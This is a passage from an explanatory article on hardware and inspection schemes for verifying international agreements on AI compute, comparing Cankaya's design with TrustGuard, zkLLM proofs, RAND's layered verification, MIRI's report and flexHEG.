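A state could also expel the guards and use its chips for forbidden work the same day. The taps and auditing computers only collect evidence and cannot switch anything off. Cankaya offers no answer to this, because the design assumes that both sides want to stay hidden.

If a state left the agreement, the verifier would know at once but could no longer investigate that state's past activity, because the verifier holds only hashes and the state holds the data behind them. A cheating state that feared the next audit could therefore leave just before it. This is a reason to audit records within days, even though the system allows the verifier to wait for years.

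What happens next depends on how the other side responds, as it did with the INF Treaty. A threat to resume the race, like the one in Gan's model, is stronger if each country keeps enough chips and staff ready to carry it out, but those chips and staff would also let it break out of the agreement quickly.

### What researchers have built

Nobody has reported building Cankaya's complete system, though some parts are ordinary products. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, has used 60 commercial devices to copy and record its network traffic, but those devices don't have to withstand an attack by the building's owner. Researchers at Rice University have adapted a programmable network switch to remove hidden messages from traffic. Cankaya wants a version with its functions fixed in the circuit, which nobody has made yet.

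TrustGuard, another prototype, comes close to the idea of a simple device that supervises a powerful one. A small "sentry" checks the work of an untrusted processor before any output leaves. Its design is only 3,543 lines of code, short enough that engineers might prove mathematically that it does what it should. The researchers also tested it in simulation.

Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the auditing computers. With a system called zkLLM, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, 100 chips, or 0.05% of a 200,000-chip fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that if all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's answers broke the rules.

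That is encouraging, but 13 billion parameters is small for a language model. If the computing needed for each proof keeps growing as it did in the zkLLM tests, a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs. The proofs also use whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals, so a proof would not exactly match the recorded answer. Cankaya calls producing an exact match an open problem.

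### Other designs

Harack and colleagues propose a similar combination of simple monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they can examine secret data. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya hopes to install equipment within weeks or months, which may be realistic once the equipment has been designed and tested. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years. Trump and Xi's understanding on military decisions falls in much the same area, so it may be among the hardest to verify, even though they have found this subject the easiest to agree on.

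The 2025 RAND report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues relies less on any single device and describes six largely independent layers of verification. One is a set of security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. If each layer had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. An undeclared data centre would have no monitoring devices, and the state could use chips without the security features, but the three layers that depend on people would still have a 66% chance. These layers are a valuable addition to Cankaya's design because an engineer who knows about a secret site can report it wherever it is.

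In MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argued that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that states could often make up for this by giving each other more access, such as physical inspections of data centres. Cankaya's guards are another example of this approach.

These groups agree on much, but they are not independent. Scher co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, and he and Baker both commented on Cankaya's draft. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Engineers with experience of attacking such systems have not yet tested the design.

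Of these approaches, flexHEG would be the most effective against a state that openly withdraws. Its designers describe two kinds of treaty. In the first, the sealed guarantee processors only help states prove what their chips have done. In the second, the processors enforce rules that the parties have jointly signed, which block forbidden work even if a chip's owner wants to run it. Under the second kind, a state that withdrew would have to break open its chips to escape the rules, and doing so might destroy them. But both sides would have to trust the same complex processor, and replacing today's chips would take years. Cankaya's system could protect an agreement during those years, as long as both governments still wanted to keep it.
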